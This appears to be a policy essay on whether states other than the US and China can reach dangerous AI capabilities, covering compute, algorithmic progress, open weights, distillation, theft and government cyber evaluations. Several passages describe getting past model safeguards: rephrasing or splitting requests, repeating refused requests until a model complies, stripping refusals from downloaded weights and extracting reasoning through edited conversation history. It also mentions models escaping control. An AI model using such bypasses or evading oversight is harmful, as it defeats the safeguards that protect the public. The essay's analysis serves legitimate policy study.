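Russia has able engineers, cheap energy and a government that wants its own AI, but it has very few advanced chips. The United States and its allies banned exports of these chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Nvidia closed its Russian office later that year. Russian factories cannot replace the imports. Mikron, the country's main chipmaker, works at about 90 nanometres, a standard that leading manufacturers reached around 2004. Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors for leading AI chips at 3 and 5 nanometres, the classes that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks.

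Some servers reached Russia anyway through traders in India and other third countries, much as chips reach China through South-East Asia. Russian buyers depend on these intermediaries, which Washington can pressure. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It is aimed at China, but it may also leave fewer chips for resale to Russia.

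Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, but Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, he adds that limited volumes go to some countries where demand is particularly strong, but he doesn't name them. Russia may be one of them, but it would be competing for supply with Chinese companies that are also short of chips.

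Russian developers also build on Chinese models. Yandex, the country's largest search company, started one of its 2025 models from the weights of Qwen, an open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Russian lender T-Bank adapted Qwen for its own model. Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that makes GigaChat, a chatbot that works best in Russian, says it trains its models from scratch. In November 2025 it published the weights of a GigaChat version with about 700 billion parameters. The design closely follows that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released eleven months earlier. Most claims about GigaChat's performance come from Sberbank, so how far it trails the leading models is uncertain. But it shows that a state under heavy sanctions can still train a large general-purpose model. Russia has skilled developers but is behind the two leaders, and nothing in its supply of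 chips suggests that it could overtake either of them.

Outsiders know much less about Iran and North Korea. Neither country has published a model anywhere near the frontier, and export bans keep both from buying leading chips openly. Their governments may still have bought chips through front companies, and national statistics would not show how many. A buyer that obtained 1 percent of Epoch's median estimate for China would have 6,600 H100-equivalents. That is nearly nine times the new American rule's licensing threshold for Chinese tenants, but only 0.03 percent of the world's stock.

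North Korea may also have the money for a large data centre. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Epoch puts the cost of the first building at Horinger, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, at $1.6 billion. Getting that many chips, and 42 megawatts to run them, would be much harder than getting the money. Iran's largest known effect on AI so far may come from war. Epoch judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not stop the overall expansion.

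### Whether the figures prove too much

If a small share of the world's compute made a country marginal, China would be marginal too, and the United States would be the only major AI power. China has about a seventh of the American share, and its flagship Huawei site is a fourteenth the size of the largest American one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China's chip shortage will worsen as models become more demanding.

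Defenders of the two-power view can answer that China's models are close to the frontier despite its lack of chips. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads by around 6.5 months. The institute calculates that a training compute advantage of about 16 to 1 would by itself give a lead of 13 months. Chinese laboratories close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese officials reject accusations that a leading laboratory distilled American models improperly.

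The answer keeps China among the leaders but weakens the argument, because it implies that a country can stay close with a small fraction of the leader's compute. China would then differ from Russia or France in the absolute size of its resources, which include two or three million H100-equivalents, some 4,000 elite researchers and about $100 billion a year in spending. No other country outside the United States is known to have all three. These absolute amounts support premise 1 better than national shares do. But the premise then depends on how much compute is enough to follow closely, and more states could reach that amount later. They could also use distillation, although they would still need chips to train the resulting model.

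### States that make or host the hardware

Premise 1 is also wrong about chip production. The United States has most of the finished chips but does not make most of them. Taiwan's TSMC produces 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory. None of these three countries has a frontier developer, yet a war over Taiwan or a Dutch export ban could slow every frontier developer. Both the United States and China are exposed to shocks in chip supply, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed.

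These countries have a great deal of leverage over frontier AI but contribute little to its risks directly. A country with a monopoly on lithography machines would still need chips, researchers and money to train a frontier model.

The Gulf states and several European and Asian countries are trying to buy their way in. In 2025 Epoch AI listed, among planned sites:

- a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of power, built by the Emirati company G42 and operated with American companies;
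- a one-gigawatt campus in France for close to 500,000 chips, with French and Emirati money, due in 2028;
- a Saudi project by the company Humain, with up to 500 megawatts, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips;
- a South Korean site of up to 3 gigawatts, at a cost of as much as $35 billion.

If the developers finish these sites, the American and Chinese shares by location could fall. Many such sites are never built at their announced size, though, and the leaders are expanding too. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By Epoch's rough conversion, the French campus would have about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. That would make it the largest in the world today, but a campus of that size may be ordinary by 2028.

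Hosting a data centre also gives a state less than owning and using one. American companies are to be the main users of the Abu Dhabi campus, and the US government can withhold the next generation of chips if it objects to how a host uses the current one. In the French case, by contrast, Epoch lists the French developer Mistral as a user. A government that controls the site and has a capable national developer is the most likely to use bought chips to train its own model, though it would still depend on American chips.

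### Reaching a capability first and holding it later

The concentration of compute, talent and money is good evidence about who will reach a new capability first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Very few governments could pay for that, and even fewer could get the chips. A state such as Russia is very unlikely to develop a new capability before any American or Chinese lab does, unless it finds a cheap method that those labs have missed.

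National shares of compute are a much poorer guide to who will have the same capability a few years later. A share compares one country's compute with everyone else's, but the compute needed to train and run a model of a given capability doesn't depend on how much the leaders own. States other than the United States and China together have about 18 percent of the compute delivered since 2022. If their share of the stock at the end of 2025 is the same, they have around 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly fifty times what Horinger has. That amount can grow even if their share shrinks every year. As training comes to need less compute, the same chips can also train more capable models, and a state that downloads an open-weight model needs only enough chips to run it.

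## How fast a given capability gets cheaper to build

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) model this trend in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to explain how a capability can spread to many actors while the same few stay ahead.

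### From money to performance

A developer spends i dollars on compute for a training run. A function f_h, for hardware price-performance, converts the money into a number of operations. Another function, f_a, for algorithmic efficiency, converts the operations into the performance p of the finished model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do as a result, such as write working software. Performance tends to rise steadily with compute, but a capability may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some threshold.

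Each year, chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more out of each operation, so the same investment buys higher performance. This performance effect leads to an access effect, in which actors with less money can afford a given capability. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to build this year. Next year, $100 million will buy higher performance than the capability requires. Since performance rises with spending, a smaller sum will then be enough to build it.

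Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a "secondary actor" with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. After one round of progress the large investor can train one, after another the secondary actor can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has gone well beyond X. A mid-tier state is in the position of the secondary actor.

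### Why the leaders stay in front

Suppose performance depends only on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them. If everyone can buy the same chips and use the same methods, a leader that always spends 100 times as much as a follower always has 100 times the effective compute. The follower reaches each of the leader's past performance levels after a fixed delay, which is the time progress takes to make training 100 times cheaper. Faster progress shortens this delay but doesn't eliminate it.

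In practice, the leaders' budgets also grow. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, so OpenAI's spending on its largest model nearly tripled each year after GPT-3. This growth lengthens the delay before others can match capabilities the leader has yet to reach, but the price of matching an existing model keeps falling regardless.

Secrecy can slow the fall in cost. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Several large companies also design their own chips, which may give them cheaper compute than anyone else can buy. Costs fall more slowly for a follower that gets only some of the improvements. Methods still spread when staff change employers, details leak or other researchers discover them independently.

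Followers can catch up more easily when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from a better one, and everyone else has caught up. A task can also have a practical ceiling, beyond which models keep improving but the improvement no longer matters. Direct contests such as financial trading favor leaders, because whoever has even a slightly better model may take most of the winnings.

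### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. One is the moving frontier, which a government might target to learn how quickly AI is advancing. The other is a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, while the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly after someone first gets there.

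Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls therefore can't stop people from assembling eight chips in a basement, but they could realistically limit how many players build the clusters that train frontier models.

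Much of the dispute over non-frontier states comes from confusing the frontier with fixed capabilities. Premise 1 is about the frontier and the reply is about fixed capabilities, so both can be true. Kissinger and Allison discuss both in their article. They write about the frontier when they describe "two AI superpowers" and about a fixed capability when they fear that small groups will make deadly viruses.

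Toner finds a similar muddle among people who want to stop dangerous models from spreading. In public they talk about terrorists and seem to want indefinite restrictions. When she presses them, many turn out to be at least as worried about AI systems taking over, and to want a delay of a year or two. She proposes using such a delay as an adaptation buffer, but only for misuse. Loss of control could be either kind of target. If only the most advanced systems of the day could escape control, watching the frontier would be enough. But Pilz and colleagues point out that if every model above some level of performance is uncontrollable, falling costs will let more and more actors build one, even if the leaders recognise the danger and hold back.

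### From $1 billion to $10 million

Suppose a capability first appears in a model whose training run cost $1 billion, and a mid-tier state can spend $10 million on a run of its own. If hardware gives h times as many operations per dollar each year, and algorithms need a times fewer operations each year for the same performance, the wait in years is

t = ln(1,000,000,000 / 10,000,000) / ln(h × a)

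The numerator is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the price-performance of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years, which makes h about 1.41. Estimates of a vary much more. If a is 3, training gets 4.2 times cheaper each year and the wait is 3.2 years. The wait falls to 2.2 years if a is 6 and to 1.5 years if a is 16. With better hardware alone, it would be 13 years.

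The table gives the number of years for the cost of a run to fall from $1 billion today to the amount shown. In the last column, the follower has to keep using today's chips at today's prices.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, no better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
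| 16 times | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The last column applies to a country such as Russia if export bans keep it from getting each new generation of chips. At the three higher rates, losing all hardware progress delays it by between a couple of months and a year. Paying smugglers five times the market price would add between half a year and just over a year. These obstacles matter more if they limit the total number of chips a country can get.

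If the leader's budget triples every year and a is 3, a capability that the leader first reaches a year from now will take the follower 3.9 years to match instead of 3.2. A rich leader can therefore keep extending its lead even as the follower acquires older capabilities.

### Where the rates come from

The lowest of the three rates, 2 times a year, is adapted from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which analysed hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that algorithmic progress doubled effective compute about every eight months, which is growth of 2.8 times a year. It also puts the total gain over the period at about 22,000-fold, or 2.5 times a year over eleven years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a criticism that the method credits better algorithms with some of the benefit of bigger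 models, and that correcting for this may cut the estimate by about a factor of ten. Dividing the total gain by ten would leave 2 times a year, the rate in the first row of the table.

Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Epoch AI estimates a factor of about 6 a year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, estimates about 16. Epoch's estimate depends on an assumption, stated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute whether the model is large or small.

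A separate dataset suggests why the estimates differ so much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by training compute and score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3 times a year. The paper also looked for the smallest model from any of ten major developers that reached a fairly low score. The compute required fell 50-fold from January 2023, which is 6 or 7 times a year if it took about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, or roughly 60 to 90 times a year.

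So 3 is a reasonable rate for what everyone learns, and 6 for what the best-run companies achieve. MIRI's 16 is within the range of these measurements, but the most extreme results are the least useful for forecasting. A very small model can do well on one test because its makers distilled it from a larger model or trained it on material very similar to the test, and it may be far weaker at anything else.

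A newcomer would probably start out less efficient than established companies. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. In the $10 million example, a state 2.3 times less efficient than the leader would wait up to seven months longer than the leader, and one 60 times less efficient would wait 1.3 to 2.8 years longer, depending on how fast costs fall. The same study supports premise 1, because it finds that training compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Clever methods have mattered much more for reducing the cost of older levels of performance than for advancing the frontier.

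### Whether small budgets catch up entirely

A state that needs only a fixed capability doesn't have to catch up with the leaders. But there is also an argument that it eventually would. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model it trains. Both begin at $1,000, and both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Performance follows a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs:

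L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is effective compute. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction in loss takes a much larger multiple of compute than the one before.

With these numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers widens for 3.3 years, to about 0.20, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the other developer. The gap then narrows to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much, because both models are approaching the same minimum loss and the leader has little room left to improve. Under an older scaling law with a smaller exponent, the gap starts to narrow after about ten years.

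The assumptions can't hold indefinitely. After twenty years the leader would be spending more than $100 trillion on a single training run, roughly the annual output of the world economy. The authors checked what happens if the leader's growth slows or stops after five years, and found little difference in the gap. Their comparison with real models is less reassuring. Models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best ones, but among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing, though the authors call the data inconclusive.

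The larger problem is that a small gap in loss does not always mean a small gap in what models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, shows that it depends on how capability is measured. If a measure has an upper limit, such as the share of questions answered correctly, the developers' scores must converge because both end up close to the limit. If it has no limit, their scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. If it grows faster, the leader has a lasting advantage.

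Their example is two software engineers who use AI. One gives the model tasks of a few hours and wants fewer mistakes. Cheap models will in time be nearly as good for her as expensive ones, because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. The other wants to hand over ever longer projects, so the most expensive model remains better for him. Chess already resembles the first engineer's case. A program with more computing power still beats one with less, but any cheap smartphone can now defeat the world champion.

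Many of the capabilities in this dispute do little additional harm as they improve past a certain threshold. Fogelson and colleagues note that the harm from guiding a novice through the key steps towards a biological weapon may come almost entirely from crossing that threshold, with little added by a better guide. They argue that export controls can delay an adversary from gaining such capabilities but not stop it. Other capabilities have no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can hit and how well it adapts to active defenders, and a state with a small budget could remain permanently behind in these. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that followers may take a long time to catch up, and that leaders can pull further ahead before the gap starts to close.

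### Advances that pay off only at large scale

The arithmetic and the Meek Models argument both assume that a better algorithm helps a small developer as much as a large one. There is now good evidence that many better algorithms help large developers more. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested several advances on small language models. The advances it had classed as useful at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The ones it had classed as dependent on scale made the smallest models worse, and only broke even as the models grew. The most important scale-dependent advance is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which the paper estimates cuts compute by a factor of 20 to 50 in large runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a co-author of the first paper,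 guesses that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of all gains so far.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reaches a similar result with a different method. The researchers took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Altogether, they could find less than a 100-fold gain for small models between 2012 and 2023, compared with Ho's 22,000-fold. That is a gain of at most 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the $1 billion run would take six years to fall to $10 million.

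That evidence matters a good deal for individuals and university laboratories, but less for a state with $10 million. At the price Meek Models uses, 10^17 operations per dollar, the state can buy 10^24 operations. The smallest runs in these scaling experiments used about 10^16, a hundred million times fewer. Sanderson and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, help most above 10^23 operations, which is also within the state's budget.

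The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a run of about this size for its V3 model. It said training took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performs similarly or worse, took 30.8 million hours on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the total excludes earlier experiments. But DeepSeek's savings came largely from scale-dependent methods, so a few million dollars is evidently enough to benefit from at least some of them.

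Future advances could still be out of reach if they only work at 10^26 operations or more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms don't help a developer that lacks the compute to exploit them. That can't have been true in recent years, because the compute needed for a fixed score fell 50-fold. A milder version is plausible and would mean longer waits than the middle rows of the table suggest.

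### Small models on ordinary computers

Models of a given ability have also become cheaper to run. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study by a researcher at the American institute RAND, measured how small a useful model can be. It took the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight language models from the site Hugging Face and averaged six tests for each model. It then tracked the size of the smaller models that had beaten a given average by each date. The size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the list averaged only 52 percent, so these were far from the strongest systems of the time.

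Puri then estimated the computing power needed to run various harmful campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. He started from real cases, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and a business email fraud that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each into the texts, images and voice recordings it required, measured the computation each item needed on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Most of the campaigns could run on one V100 or one high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than even the upper estimates required.

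He also measured ordinary commercial and scientific uses, such as predicting protein structures, and found that they needed more computing power than the attacks. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the fraudsters would therefore also stop many legitimate users.

The study shows how cheap it has become to produce fraudulent messages, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. None of the campaigns would kill people on a large scale, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry them out successfully. The tenfold fall is in model size, not training cost. A developer may use more compute than before to train a capable small model, which users can then benefit from at almost no cost.

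### What a cheaper training run leaves out

The $10 million pays for the compute in one successful run. A state also needs people who can keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, choose the right settings and notice when a run is going wrong. Pilz and colleagues stress that compute alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Developers also spend compute on trial runs, many of which fail. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, the most efficient models got about 40 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient. A state that has never trained a large model should expect to need several attempts, and five would cost $50 million in compute alone. Many governments could afford that, including Russia's. Russia also has developers with this experience already, whereas a country that had to recruit them abroad would find training a model much harder.

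Data may remain an obstacle for longer. Most general text is available on the internet, and better algorithms reduce the amount a model needs. But a dangerous capability may depend on specialised material, such as unpublished laboratory results or records of real intrusions into computer networks, and falling compute prices don't make that material easier to get. A state with its own weapons scientists or hackers may already have some of it.

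A state's computing power also limits how many copies of the finished model it can run. If one copy needs eight H100s, a state with 6,600 H100-equivalents could run about 800 copies at once, while the world's stock at the end of 2025 could run nearly three million. Eight hundred copies are far more than enough for a task that needs one good adviser, such as working out how to grow a known pathogen. They may be too few to attack thousands of well-defended networks at the same time, and the leading states could use many more copies for defence.

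## How capabilities reach states that did not build them

A state can avoid most of the cost and difficulty of training a model by using one that someone else has trained. It can download open weights, use a closed model through an account, train its own model on another model's outputs, or steal a model's weights.

### Downloading open weights

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, using recent Nvidia chips. Any foreign ministry could have obtained the weights the same way.

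The main cost of this route is hardware. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has at least 2 trillion parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights fill at least 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 25 chips, or in practice four servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its V3 training run, the four servers cost $64 an hour.

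A state without enough chips can try to rent them abroad. The American rule of November 2026 on rented compute covers companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. But the rule's threshold still lets each data centre rent out enough chips to run more than 20 copies of Kimi K3, though other sanctions may forbid such rentals.

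Once a model's weights are public, nobody can stop a state from downloading an exact copy. Governments already commonly get models this way. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter article by a co-author of an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 40 government-backed language models whose makers disclose how they built them. Of these, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. Russian companies such as Yandex have also built on Chinese weights.

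A state that downloads a model still depends partly on its supplier. The supplier can't switch off the downloaded copy, but a state that wants a better model has to wait for the next release. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, compares China's open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment China once supplied to poorer countries, which then found it hard to switch suppliers.

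### Using a closed model through an account

A state with no chips of its own can use a more capable model through a subscription or a paid connection to the developer's servers. Starting costs little. A long simulated cyberattack with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, costs about $85 at list prices.

The developer can still refuse or cut off a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, Iran or North Korea, so users there have to use a reseller, a front company or a false identity. This can work for small-scale use. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. Heavy use for an obviously dangerous purpose is harder to hide.

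Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. Access was briefly suspended worldwide on 12 June, according to *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in Turkey's Daily Sabah. Washington later reversed the decision, but foreign customers had seen that they could suddenly lose access to a closed model.

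Customers get the developer's public version, with its safeguards on. It may be as good as the model without them for everyday work, but it can be much worse for the uses that matter to catastrophic risk, because the developer has specifically tried to block those. Customers can sometimes get around the blocks by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, until the developer fixes the weakness.

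### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a state with temporary access to a model use its outputs to train a lasting copy. The state has to pay for the outputs and the training run, and it still needs chips and skilled staff, though fewer than it would need to reach the same level alone.

Developers can make it harder to extract capabilities from their models. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that industrial-scale extraction attempts had targeted its models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic responded by preventing users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that had let them extract the model's reasoning. It also separated its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

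Legal measures have so far been mostly threats. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Washington could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. By mid-November it had sanctioned none, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Another Lawfare article argues that such penalties are unlikely to work because Chinese cities reward companies for building capable models. The offence itself is also disputed. More than 20 technology companies argued in a joint letter that distillation is distinct from unlawful misappropriation, and CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that every major laboratory uses the technique.

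A distilled model learns only from the answers its makers collected from the original model. If the original refuses to write attack code, those answers will include few examples of it. A state can avoid both refusals and monitoring by distilling from a downloaded open model instead, but that model will be weaker.

### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only one of the four routes that gives a state its own copy of a frontier model, without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that closed developers are investing vast resources to prevent theft (CNAS, 2024). The file would fit on a portable hard drive, but the thief needs an insider or a long, undetected intrusion to get it, and then enough chips to run the model.

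The cost of stealing a leading model's weights is hard to estimate, since neither thieves nor companies have much reason to publish what they know. Less guarded weights have leaked: in early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A leading company's most valuable model is presumably much better protected, but the states most interested in stealing it also have experienced intelligence services. A successful theft would shorten a state's lag behind the frontier to almost nothing, so estimates of the lag based on published models are reliable only if developers keep their weights secure.

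### The British study of July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models, puts open models 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

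AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had picked as candidates for the most cyber-capable open model when they were released. The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a code or attacking a website. Eighteen suited someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt.

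At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, across about 20 machines in four sections of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before it.

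| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, 70 narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
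| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The last row doesn't fit the headline figure. Sonnet 4.5 was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new, so on the simulated network DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

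The open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek $0.28. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. But at the DeepSeek prices, a state can easily afford several attempts.

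DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testers. The model sometimes refused narrow tasks, mostly ones that involved reverse-engineering a program, but it complied after the testers repeated the request a few times.

AISI gives several reasons for caution about the result. It didn't try to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, which makes them easier than well-defended real ones. The study covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI says it supports no conclusions about other fields. It also doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The apparent narrowing since 2025 depends on only two recent models, one of which did poorly on the network.

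### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI reached a similar result with different tests. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models varied widely by test. On a set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Mythos Preview 93 percent, and on school mathematics competitions the leading models were all close to full marks. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on this test CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. Public tests on which the best models score near full marks therefore make a follower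 look closer to them than it is. Z.ai could also have trained its model on material resembling a public test, but not on material resembling CAISI's private one.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks in building exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The biology test didn't check whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a pathogen. CAISI tested the model only with prompts, but someone running it on their own servers could remove its refusals altogether.

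### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and has since published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together before the weights were published. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

The main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can. Crashing the program earns partial credit, as do other lesser results, and the highest level is the ability to run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.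 Kimi K3 did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average.

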